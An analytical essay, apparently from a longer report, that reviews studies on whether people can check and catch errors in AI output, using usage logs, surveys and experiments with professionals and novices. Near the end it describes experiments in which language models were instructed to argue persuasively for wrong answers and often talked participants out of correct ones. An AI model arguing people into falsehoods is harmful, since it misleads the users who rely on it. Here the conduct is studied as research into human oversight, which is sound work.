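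In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, 82% said that AI had increased the scope of their work, and 27% said it saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. The second group is especially relevant because people often pay for work they can't do themselves. They also pay when they are busy, so the 27% will include some who could have done the work and judged it well. The survey covered regular Claude users, about 30% of whom worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

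OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a stronger claim from employees. Of 9,000 workers surveyed at almost 100 firms, three-quarters said they could now complete tasks they previously could not. Their examples included reviewing code, automating spreadsheets and designing custom versions of ChatGPT. Someone who had never programmed may well struggle to check a script. But the last example is new to everyone because it depends on ChatGPT itself. Workers at firms that have bought the product may also be more enthusiastic about it than other workers.

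OpenAI also found that coding-related messages from workers outside engineering, IT and research had grown by an average of 36% in six months. Coding could have become a larger or smaller share of these workers' AI use, depending on whether the 36% measures messages per worker or in total. A 36% rise per worker would mean that coding's share was growing, since the average worker sent only 30% more messages over a full year. If the 36% is a rise in total coding messages, coding's share probably fell, because the total number of messages from enterprise customers grew about eightfold over the year.

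When people say that they "could not" do something before, they may also mean that they did not have time. *To Boldly Go* describes developers who got round to work that had seemed worthwhile but never urgent, such as building small tools for their own use. One spent an hour automating a job and saved 80 hours of manual work. Like the engineers at Anthropic who used Claude for neglected documentation, these developers lacked time more than knowledge, so they may be able to check the result.

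### Why the percentages differ

These studies give very different impressions of how much AI use goes beyond what people normally do. The table shows what each main figure measures.

| Figure | Source | Share of what? | What was measured | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Appel and colleagues | Conversations on Claude.ai | The user could not have done the task alone | Claude |
| 16.8% | Chin and Richmond | Work-related ChatGPT messages | The task belongs to another occupation | A model, using O*NET |
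| 43.5% | Chin and Richmond | The same messages, without generic ones | The task belongs to another occupation | A model, using O*NET |
| 59% | Yang and colleagues | Requests to Perplexity's agent in eight fields | The task is outside the field the user searches about most | A model |
| 75% | OpenAI | Surveyed workers | The worker can complete tasks they previously could not | The workers |

The figures of 16.8% and 43.5% refer to the same messages. Out of every 1,000 messages, 168 concern another occupation and 218 concern the user's own, so 386 concern a particular occupation. The 168 are 16.8% of all messages and 43.5% of those 386. The smaller figure is better for describing how people use ChatGPT at work, and the larger one for describing how often specialised requests fall outside the user's own occupation.

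The 75% is a share of people, and a worker can say yes after only a few new tasks, perhaps just one. Suppose 12% of conversations involve something the user could not have done alone, and these are spread randomly among users. After 11 conversations each, about 75% of users would have had at least one such conversation. The match is a coincidence, since the two figures come from different products and populations, but the calculation shows that a small share of conversations can affect most users.

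The 12% and the 16.8% are closer in size but measure different things. A marketer who asks for help with a simple budget is doing finance work they could probably have done alone. The senior engineer who was new to Rust was working within their occupation, but on something they may not have been able to do.

These figures don't measure how often people cannot check an answer. The 12% may not be even a rough upper limit, because people can't always check work they could have done themselves. A historian, for example, may be unable to check someone else's essay on the causes of a war.

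Suppose that users cannot check 60% of the 12% of tasks they could not do alone, and 10% of the 88% they could. They then cannot check 16% of all tasks (0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 10%). More than half of these are tasks they could have done themselves, because such tasks are so much more common. If users could check every task they were able to do, the total would be 7.2%. The 60% and 10% are invented, and nobody has measured the real values for a representative set of everyday tasks.

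### What people do without AI

Usage logs also lack the baseline needed to show whether AI use concentrates on tasks people cannot check. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing one. It compares nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products, from two weeks in April 2026, against official statistics on how Americans spend their time and what their jobs involve.

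Over 86% of the conversations were unrelated to work. Among these, government services and civic obligations were over-represented almost twentyfold relative to the time people spend on them. Legal, financial and educational matters were also over-represented. Many people would find it hard to check advice on these subjects, so this looks like evidence that people disproportionately bring AI tasks they would struggle to check.

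Time is a poor baseline, however. People spend many hours watching television and have few questions about it, but an hour spent applying for a permit may raise ten, so we should expect government services to be over-represented even if people could check every answer. Some of the answers are also easy to check, because a user who asks which form to fill in can look at the form. But a user who asks whether they qualify for a benefit may not find out for months, and if they wrongly conclude that they don't, they may never apply and so never find out.

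Iscenko and colleagues compared the work tasks people brought to AI with the full list of tasks in O*NET. They scored the expertise each task requires by the words in its description, on the theory that specialised work needs rarer and more specialised words. The most over-represented tasks were cognitive ones that require the least expertise by this measure, such as rewriting news reports in another language. The score can mislead, so this finding is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that people mainly bring AI work that is beyond them. For example, the description of the translation task uses ordinary words, but someone who doesn't speak the other language can't tell whether the translation is right.

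A different measure suggests the opposite. Appel and colleagues estimated the education that each O*NET task requires. The tasks in their Claude data averaged 14.4 years, compared with 13.2 years for tasks in the economy as a whole. The two studies cover different products and use different measures, and neither compares the tasks people bring to AI with the other tasks those same people face. If lawyers use AI more than cooks do, the tasks in the logs will require more education than average even if every lawyer brings only the easiest part of the job.

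The diary study suggested earlier could avoid this problem. Researchers might message several hundred people at random moments over a few weeks to ask what they need to get done and which of those tasks they are taking to AI.

Finding out what people can check is harder. Specialists could take a random sample of the tasks and write two answers to each, one sound and one with a serious mistake of the kind current models make. Each participant would see one of the two and decide whether to rely on it, using as much time and as many outside sources as they normally would. The sound answers are needed because a participant who rejects everything would catch every error. If people reject 70% of the flawed answers but also 60% of the sound ones, most of their rejections reflect general suspicion rather than mistakes they found.

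The researchers could then compare how well people tell sound answers from flawed ones on the tasks they take to AI and on the tasks they don't. If people do much worse on the tasks they take to AI, their use is concentrated on work they are bad at checking. Suppose they catch 50% of the errors in the first group and 60% in the second. With 1,000 flawed answers in each group, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person would judge several answers. A study of this size seems feasible, although specialists would need a lot of time to prepare the answers.

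Ideally, the researchers would also provide AI to a random selection of the participants who don't yet use it. If those participants took on more work they could not check than the others did, the researchers could attribute the difference to AI. They could also see whether people had previously left that work undone, paid a professional to do it or struggled through it alone.

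## How much people check what they get back

Even users who could spot a mistake have to check the answer to find it. Conversation records show some of this checking, because people often question an answer, ask for changes or request an explanation. Others take the answer and leave, and the records don't show what they do next.

### Checking when more is at stake

The Stanford finding mentioned earlier, that over half of conversations with Claude involve consequential tasks, comes from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied a random sample of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A model read and labelled each one, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of similar conversations.

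The model sorted tasks into four tiers by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Tier | Example | Share of tasks with clear stakes | Share of all conversations | Users mainly reworked the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% | 46% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for one's team | 24% | 16% | 49% |
| Consequential | A delicate email to a client | 44% | 29% | 60% |
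| High-stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 8% | 52% |

The "over half" figure excludes the 34% of conversations in which the model found no task with clear stakes. Of all conversations, about 37% were in the top two tiers. However, the model was instructed to exclude plain questions that produce no document or other deliverable. A question about the dose of a medicine could therefore be excluded, although a wrong answer might do more harm than a clumsy email.

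The model also labelled the main way each user engaged with Claude's output: using it unmodified, asking for an explanation or further detail, reworking it for their own purposes, criticising it and requesting specific changes, or rejecting it. Unmodified use fell steadily as the stakes rose, from 21% of conversations in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest. Reworking was the most common response in every tier, but its share was largest in the second-highest tier. Requests for explanation rose from 11% in the consequential tier to 21% in the high-stakes tier. These percentages are shares within each tier, so high-stakes conversations in which users mainly asked for explanation make up less than 2% of all conversations.

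Shao and colleagues interpret the change in the highest tier in two ways. When presenting their results, they describe users as scrutinising high-stakes output most closely before relying on it. In their conclusion, they note that users rework and criticise output less in the highest tier, and warn that human oversight may weaken "precisely where it matters most".

Asking for an explanation can be a way of checking an answer, but how well this works depends on what the user can do with the reply. A tenant might ask Claude why a draft lease contains an indemnity clause. If Claude replies that the tenant would have to pay for damage by the landlord's contractors, the tenant may realise that they never agreed to this, but they probably can't tell if the reply misstates the law. Other people ask for explanations without doubting the answer. In 70% of all the conversations, users were trying to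 learn or understand something.

Reworking an answer isn't necessarily a better check. Somebody who changes the names in a contract, shortens it and softens the tone has reworked it without finding out whether it would hold up in court. The model also gave each conversation only one label for engagement, so a user who asked for an explanation and then fixed the mistake it revealed would count under only one of these. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 in the lowest tier, which gave users more chances to do both.

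The mix of tasks also differs between tiers. About 24% of legal and financial conversations were high-stakes, twice the overall share, and people often seek legal advice to understand their position rather than to get a document they can edit. This difference in tasks could by itself produce more requests for explanation. The fall from 60% to 52% is therefore weak evidence that people check less when the stakes are highest. The steady fall in unmodified use is better evidence that they take more care, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors.

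The labels are also less certain than the sample size suggests. For each measure, the researchers compared a model's labels with their own on ten public conversations. The labels initially matched 56% of the time, and the researchers revised the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten. Even on ten conversations not used to revise the instructions, a model that labels 74% of conversations correctly would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

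### Work that looks finished

People seem to question an answer less when it is a finished product. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were less likely than users in the others to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points) and point out missing context (5.2 points). With this many conversations, the margin of error on each difference is at most about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all three.

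Users questioned Claude's reasoning less often in conversations with artifacts, even though they were at least as involved. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result over several exchanges. We would expect more questioning from them, because in the sample as a whole, users who refined the result were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't.

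One explanation Anthropic considers is that polished work looks as if it needs no further questions. Another is that accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as the layout of an app, than for others, such as a legal analysis. Users may also check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague, or may silently compare Claude's claims with what they know. Running a script on a case with a known answer is a better check than asking Claude whether the script is correct, but only the question appears in the conversation. Checking outside the chat is a more convincing explanation for code, which users can run, than for written reports.

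The sample includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it omits everyone who stopped after Claude's first answer. Some of them had asked something simple, but others may have been the users who checked least.

### Edits and checks after the chat

In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks, including analysing data, reading documents and maintaining records. According to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

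This appears to conflict with the Stanford study, in which unmodified use did not exceed 21% in any tier, but the two may measure different things. If a marketer asked Claude to revise a brochure five times and then changed one word of the final version, the Stanford researchers would probably label this reworking, while the marketer would report a minor edit. Only 6% of outputs in the survey were wholly unchanged, which fits the Stanford researchers' suspicion that many people edit the text after leaving the chat.

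Workers described how much they edited AI's output for each task, so someone who uses AI for a task every hour counts no more than someone who uses it for that task once a month. The 66% is therefore also not the share of all AI-written documents that go out with little editing.

Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality. It also isn't a direct measure of how much people check. An accountant who reads every line of a summary may correct only one wrong date, while someone who rewrites the introduction because it sounds stiff may never look at the figures.

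One in five respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, most often data analysis. A competent analyst checks the results before passing them on. When AI does the analysis, the person who asked for it has to check the results, and they may have used an analyst before because they couldn't do the work themselves.

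Scientists should be better placed than most people to check work in their own field, and many spend a lot of time doing so. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, MIT FutureTech and elsewhere surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI output, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). A quarter of seven hours is an hour and three-quarters.

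Codreanu and colleagues also describe a bottleneck in a different kind of checking, the testing of hypotheses. AI can speed up proposing hypotheses and analysing data, but a test may still require a physical experiment, and scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This slows research, but at least the scientists know which ideas they haven't tested. An office worker who accepts a series of plausible summaries is unlikely to keep track of which claims nobody has verified.

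Scientists' conversations with ChatGPT suggest that they check more demanding work more closely. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests on average. Within the same kind of scientific task, they followed up more often when a request needed greater expertise. They may have checked these answers more carefully, or the answers may have been worse and needed another attempt.

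### Errors that leave no complaint

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study in which people from two community groups wrote poems about environmental change. Claude wrote that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the study did not involve memory. Illingworth noticed the error because he had co-written the study, and he thinks he could not have detected it from the summary alone if the paper had been someone else's. Another reader might have thanked Claude and repeated the figure, and the conversation would have looked like a success.

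Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to find out how common such cases are by analysing 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection in which people received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing what they wrote. AI models judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of the conversations. In 12% of these failures, the problem was visible from the user's reaction, such as a complaint or correction. In 79%, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

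Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures that were invisible. In the most common type, the walkaway, the user stops replying before getting what they came for, and many of these people may have seen that the answer was useless. In another type, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the model states something false with confidence and the user accepts it. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never reacted to the answer in writing. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

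To see whether only old models had this problem, Potts and Sudhof had newer ones answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and models released since would presumably do better. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible. We can learn little from that result about how well people notice newer models' mistakes, because no user read the new answers.

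The researchers had some of the same difficulty as the users. A thorough human review of a single conversation could require extensive research, so they left most of the labelling to AI. Their labelling models were much more capable than the ones in the original conversations, which made mistakes easier to find. There may be no stronger model to label conversations with the latest models, so both the user and the labeller could miss some errors.

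Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users and to code being easy to check, and suggest worrying more about subjects in which users seldom complain. A lack of complaints about legal or medical answers could mean that the answers are good or that users can't tell when they are bad.

A simple calculation shows how far complaints can mislead. Assume that people could not have done 12% of their tasks alone, in line with Claude's estimate in the previous section. On these tasks, the AI is right 60% of the time and users notice 10% of its errors. On the other 88%, it is right 70% of the time and users notice 70% of its errors. Apart from the 12% and 88%, the numbers are invented. Out of 10,000 tasks, we get:

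| | User could not do alone | User could do alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 480 | 2,640 | 3,120 |
| Noticed errors | 48 | 1,848 | 1,896 |
| Undetected errors | 432 | 792 | 1,224 |

The tasks that users could not do alone account for 35% of the errors they miss but less than 3% of the errors they notice. If users complain about every error they notice, and the developer counts every answer without a complaint as correct, the developer will conclude that the AI is right 96% of the time on the tasks users couldn't do and 79% of the time on the tasks they could. The AI is actually worse at the tasks they couldn't do. A developer who relies on these figures, or on user ratings that miss the same errors, will work mainly on the tasks where users already catch most of the mistakes.

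The distortion comes entirely from the difference in detection rates. If users noticed 70% of the errors in both groups, the tasks they couldn't do alone would account for 15% of both noticed and missed errors.

If an AI answers correctly with probability *p*, and users notice an error with probability *d* and report an error they notice with probability *k*, they will complain about a fraction (1 − *p*)*dk* of all answers. We can learn only this product from the log. A complaint rate of 4% could mean that the AI errs 4% of the time and users notice and report every error, or that it errs 40% of the time and users notice only a tenth of the errors but report all of those.

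A similar pattern appears when we compare users instead of tasks. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof studied about 21,000 WildChat conversations and found that the people most skilled at using AI seemed to get worse results. Some 64% of their conversations contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But only 22% of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation showed no sign of them, compared with 86% for the least skilled. Per 100 conversations, the most skilled users therefore had about 50 visible failures and 14 invisible ones, while the least skilled had 3 or 4 visible failures and about 21 invisible ones. Anyone who counted only complaints would think that the most skilled users had failures about 14 times as often.

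Skilled users took on harder tasks, which helps explain why they had more failures overall. The difference in visibility is partly a product of the method, because a model rated users' skill from the same conversations and gave them credit for questioning and refining answers. People who complained were therefore more likely to be rated as skilled. The ratings also measure skill at using AI, not knowledge of the subject. Someone can be good at challenging an AI's answer about tax law without knowing whether its reply is right.

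To find out how many errors users miss, someone else has to find the errors first. Specialists could check a random sample of conversations, including those without complaints, and then contact the users, with their consent, to ask whether they thought anything was wrong with the answers. It would be best to ask this before pointing out any mistakes, since people may claim to have noticed an error once they know it is there.

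## How expertise changes the chance of catching an error

Coding sessions are useful for studying the effects of expertise because they often leave evidence of whether the result worked. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had succeeded. Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" if Claude judged it successful and also found firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

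By this measure, novices succeeded in 15% of their sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher succeeded in 28–33%. These figures adjust for the kind of work, its subject and its estimated value, so the gap is not simply due to experts choosing easier tasks. The gap was proportionally wider in sessions that ran into trouble, such as repeated errors or failed tests, where 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions, meaning the session failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

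Part of the gap may reflect how much evidence people leave. A beginner who doesn't write tests or save versions of their code gives Claude less evidence to check, even if the program works. On a looser measure that includes partial success, novices reached 77% and more experienced users reached 91–92%.

A user's occupation mattered less than their expertise at the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, though managers did slightly better than the software professionals. But people outside software who choose to use a coding agent may be unusually technical, so a randomly chosen lawyer or accountant might do worse.

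A typical instruction from a novice led Claude to take about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unskilled people delegated the most. Much of that gap seems to come from the work they bring. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, among other things, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. A user can also keep control over a long run of actions. An expert who lists the rules a script must follow has made the important decisions before Claude starts, whereas a novice who asks Claude to "make it work" leaves those decisions to Claude, even if the run is short.

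The expertise rating partly reflects whether users caught errors, so these results can't show on their own that experts catch more of them. Claude based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Suppose two equally knowledgeable people each receive a script with a bug, but only one notices it. That person corrects Claude, which raises their expertise rating and also makes the session more likely to succeed. Over many sessions, this would produce a correlation between rated expertise and success even if knowledge made no difference.

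As in the other log studies, an unnoticed error can also be counted as a success. To find out whether experts catch more errors, researchers need to measure expertise before the work begins and examine the work themselves.

### A model that predicts its own definition

Ma and colleagues did both in the study that included the designer with the worthless model of staff departures. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same data-science task, the same AI agent and 30 minutes. Five were data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The researchers classed eight of them as experts, based on a survey beforehand about their experience and confidence in seven data-science skills. The eight were all five data scientists, two product managers and one software engineer.

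The designer's mistake, known as label leakage, was to predict a stand-in for departures using the same measurements that define the stand-in. An agent might label people as leavers if they work late and rarely meet their manager, then train a model to predict that label from measurements that include late work and meetings with managers. The model can predict the label correctly more than 90% of the time even if none of the people who work late ever leave. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent the whole task in one prompt during testing, it made this mistake by default, even though the instructions said that the data did not record departures.

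Novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average. Half of the novices, but only two of the eight experts, submitted example results and code that had run in full. When the researchers asked participants about their own work, however, including how they had built the label, experts scored 51% on average and novices scored 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which measurements their model used, compared with one of ten novices.

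Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of those models had label leakage. None of the 11 people who trained them noticed, although four were experts. Two other experts, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, but no novice did.

If we count only flaws in the finished notebooks, the detection rate was therefore zero for both groups. That is probably unfair to the experts, because someone who notices a flaw early and fixes it has no flawed notebook to submit. The sample is also very small. Even if each expert had a 50% chance of noticing the flaw, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. The two data scientists' success could also be luck. If two of the 15 people who trained a model had recognised the problem by chance, both would have been experts about one time in seven.

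Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. Those with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One data scientist divided the task among three subagents, which are copies of an agent that each handle part of the job. They did not look at the intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," they said, describing how they usually work. Across all participants, those who made more of the decisions themselves understood the result better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of the task (−0.59).

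Most novices seem to have been unaware of how little they were involved. Before the session, participants rated how involved they usually are when working with AI. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the session than they had said, and none was more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain the difference, since the question was about their normal work. Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were more confident in their results afterwards, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. A study of 20 people could easily miss a modest relationship, but this one offers no support for using confidence as a guide to quality.

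Some novices tried hard to check the work. The designer who felt uncomfortable about using AI kept reading the agent's output despite being unable to "really pick out issues". Another novice, a software engineer, had several agents criticise one another's work, but the completed notebook still had label leakage. Even the AI model that helped the researchers grade the notebooks sometimes missed the leakage, and they had to correct its scores. The agents in the study ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer, more capable models might avoid this mistake.

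Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses because the study covered one company and one task with a short deadline. The company originally gave job applicants several days for this task, without AI. With more time, the experts might have finished their notebooks and found the flaw. Some novices might have found it too, though the one who spent the session asking the agent questions remembered little of what it had explained.

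### Recognising good work

An experiment at IG Group, a British financial technology company, compared people who could judge a piece of work with people who could not. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked employees to outline and then write an article for the company's website. Some were web writers who did this regularly, some were marketing specialists from the same department who had never written such articles, and the rest were software developers and data scientists. The researchers randomly chose who could use the company's AI tools. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), 78 people took part, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5.

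| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

AI almost eliminated the gap between the groups in outlining. In writing, it raised the marketers' scores to the writers' level but did not improve the technologists' scores, which were 3.42 without AI and 3.38 with it.

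The marketers could check work they had never done. Olga Pirog, who led IG's work on data and AI at the time, said that they knew what good content looked like but lacked practice in writing it. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), which draws on interviews with the participants, reports that many of the technologists made the AI's text worse by editing it. They treated the article like technical documentation, shortened it too much for search engines, and cut the passages that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

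In the simple model of delegation described earlier, users never reject a right answer. But the technologists came close to doing so when they removed good material they took for padding. This suggests that people without expertise can lose out both by keeping what is wrong and by discarding what is right.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the scores. Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists simply pasted the AI's suggestions into their articles, which would not have made the text worse. Both accounts could be true of different people. It would help to know how the executives would have scored an unedited AI article. A 3.9 would mean that the technologists' edits made the article worse. A 3.4 would mean that the writers and marketers improved a mediocre draft that the technologists left mostly unchanged. The groups were also small, with about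 13 people in each combination of occupation and AI access if the researchers divided them evenly.

Better first drafts from better models will help people who leave them alone, but not people who edit out what made them good.

### What professionals do with AI output in their own field

Professionals working in their own field modify or reject some of the output AI gives them. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations for a total of 115 hours. Each participant worked with Claude on a problem from their own job that required knowledge of their field, and could also use other AI systems. Because the recordings covered the whole screen, the researchers could see what happened to the AI's output after it left the chat. In the 692 cases they labelled, participants used the output unchanged in 65.9%, modified it in 19.1% and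 rejected it in 15.0%.

An architect asked Claude for a floor plan and then rebuilt it in design software, keeping the division into zones but correcting how people would move through the lobby. A chat log would include Claude's plan but not the architect's corrections.

Legal professionals stood out, modifying 41% of outputs and using 57% unchanged, which leaves about 2% rejected. People in science and computing used 79% unchanged. The lawyers may have been more careful or may have received worse drafts. Legal documents also have to fit a particular client and set of facts, so even a sound draft usually needs changes.

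We can't tell from these figures how many errors the professionals caught, because Hayati and colleagues labelled what people did with each output, not whether the output was correct. The professionals caught every error if all the outputs they used unchanged were correct, but they missed about 46 if a tenth of those outputs were flawed. The study also had no novices for comparison.

### When the advice is wrong

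Researchers can measure detection more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

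Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would have seen almost no difference between its least and most experienced radiologists.

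The most experienced radiologists were better than their colleagues at telling good AI suggestions from bad ones. They departed from correct suggestions slightly less often (17.7% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the least experienced), whereas they would have done so more often if they had just been more suspicious of AI. They still went wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. The researchers made up the suggestions, so an actual AI product's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

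Other studies separately measure how often people who are right keep their answer when the AI is wrong, and how often people who are wrong adopt the AI's answer when it is right. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts who judged art with professionals who did a dermatology task. Misleading advice lowered the non-experts' accuracy from 51% to 34%, and the professionals' from 51% to 44%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers that physicians gave before and after they saw a language model's advice.

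| | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Adopted right advice after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts judging art | 67% | 31% |
| Dermatology professionals | 85% | 10% |
| Physicians, all advice | 65% | 64% |
| Physicians, advice without a citation | 92% | 34% |
| Physicians, advice with a citation | 35% | 77% |

The dermatology professionals resisted wrong advice better than the non-experts did, but they also ignored nine out of ten chances to correct their own mistakes. Much of their resistance may therefore have been a general reluctance to change their minds. The two groups did different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise. But earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) also found that experts tended to discount even good advice, while novices tended to follow bad advice. Similarly,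 the experts in Zhao's portfolio experiment delegated less whether or not the AI was reliable.

The physicians were more open to advice, and on balance this helped them. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one outnumbered the reverse by almost five to one. The physicians were less than twice as likely to follow right advice (64%) as wrong advice (35%). The rest of the five-to-one ratio came from the model's accuracy, because they received useful corrections more often than misleading ones. If the model had been wrong more often, the same physicians could have done worse with AI than without it.

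The physicians followed advice more often when it had a citation, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed 77% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice when it had a citation, compared with 34% and 8% when it didn't. Answers with and without citations may have concerned different questions, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But a citation helps catch an error only if the reader opens it and finds that it doesn't support the answer, and these figures give little sign that the physicians were doing so.

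### Arguing with an adviser that is always wrong

A chatbot can also defend its answer when someone questions it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

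In the third experiment, some of the 420 participants had an adviser that argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations, and others had one that argued for the wrong answer every time. The fifth conversation was about a question the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued against that answer. The figures below show how many participants gave up their correct answer after a conversation, and exclude those who read a one-line hint instead.

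| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers became much more sceptical of the bad adviser. Those who didn't were at least as likely to believe an adviser that had been wrong every time as one that had been right every time. The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance. One-line hints that only stated the wrong answer changed 17% of minds overall, compared with 42% for conversations.

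Participants without feedback had some sense of when the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But those who resisted its false claims did not distrust it in the fifth conversation. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure that the adviser was wrong. Users who catch an AI in one mistake may likewise not check its later answers more carefully.

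People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate initial answers but were no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were modestly harder to persuade. People who began with more confidence in a correct answer were also harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues estimate that the adviser, when arguing for a falsehood, would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in the correct answer and 60% of those who were 90% confident.

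Confidence is a limited defence because confident people are often wrong. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. But an adviser arguing for the truth would persuade an estimated 77% of the people who were confident and wrong.

This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help people resist wrong advice. Most participants were psychology students, only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", and the questions were chosen to be hard for the average person. A physics graduate should find it easier to see through a false argument about gravity than someone who vaguely remembers physics from school. The adviser was also trying to mislead people, unlike most chatbots. The results may be better evidence of how people with a little knowledge respond to a fluent argument than of how experts do.

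### Looking and recognising

Someone who catches an error has to examine the part of the work that contains it and recognise that something is wrong. If *a* is the probability that they examine that part, and *b* is the probability that they recognise the error once they do, then the detection rate is

*d* = *ab*

Expertise mainly raises *b*. Suppose that an expert recognises 80% of the errors they look at, and a novice 10%. If both examine everything, these are also their detection rates, as in the earlier example. If the expert examines only a fifth of the work, their detection rate falls to 16%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, 16.8% of this expert's answers would be undetected errors, compared with 18% for a novice who examines everything and 4% for an expert who does. These numbers are invented, but they show that an expert can lose almost all the benefit of their knowledge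 by examining too little of the work.

Experts can have good reasons to check less closely, as the model of delegation showed, and those in Ma and colleagues' study who did check closely got less done in their half-hour. Checking can also be hard work even for someone with the right knowledge. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify. A radiologist who could spot a bad suggestion by studying an image for ten minutes may not take that time when forty more images are waiting.

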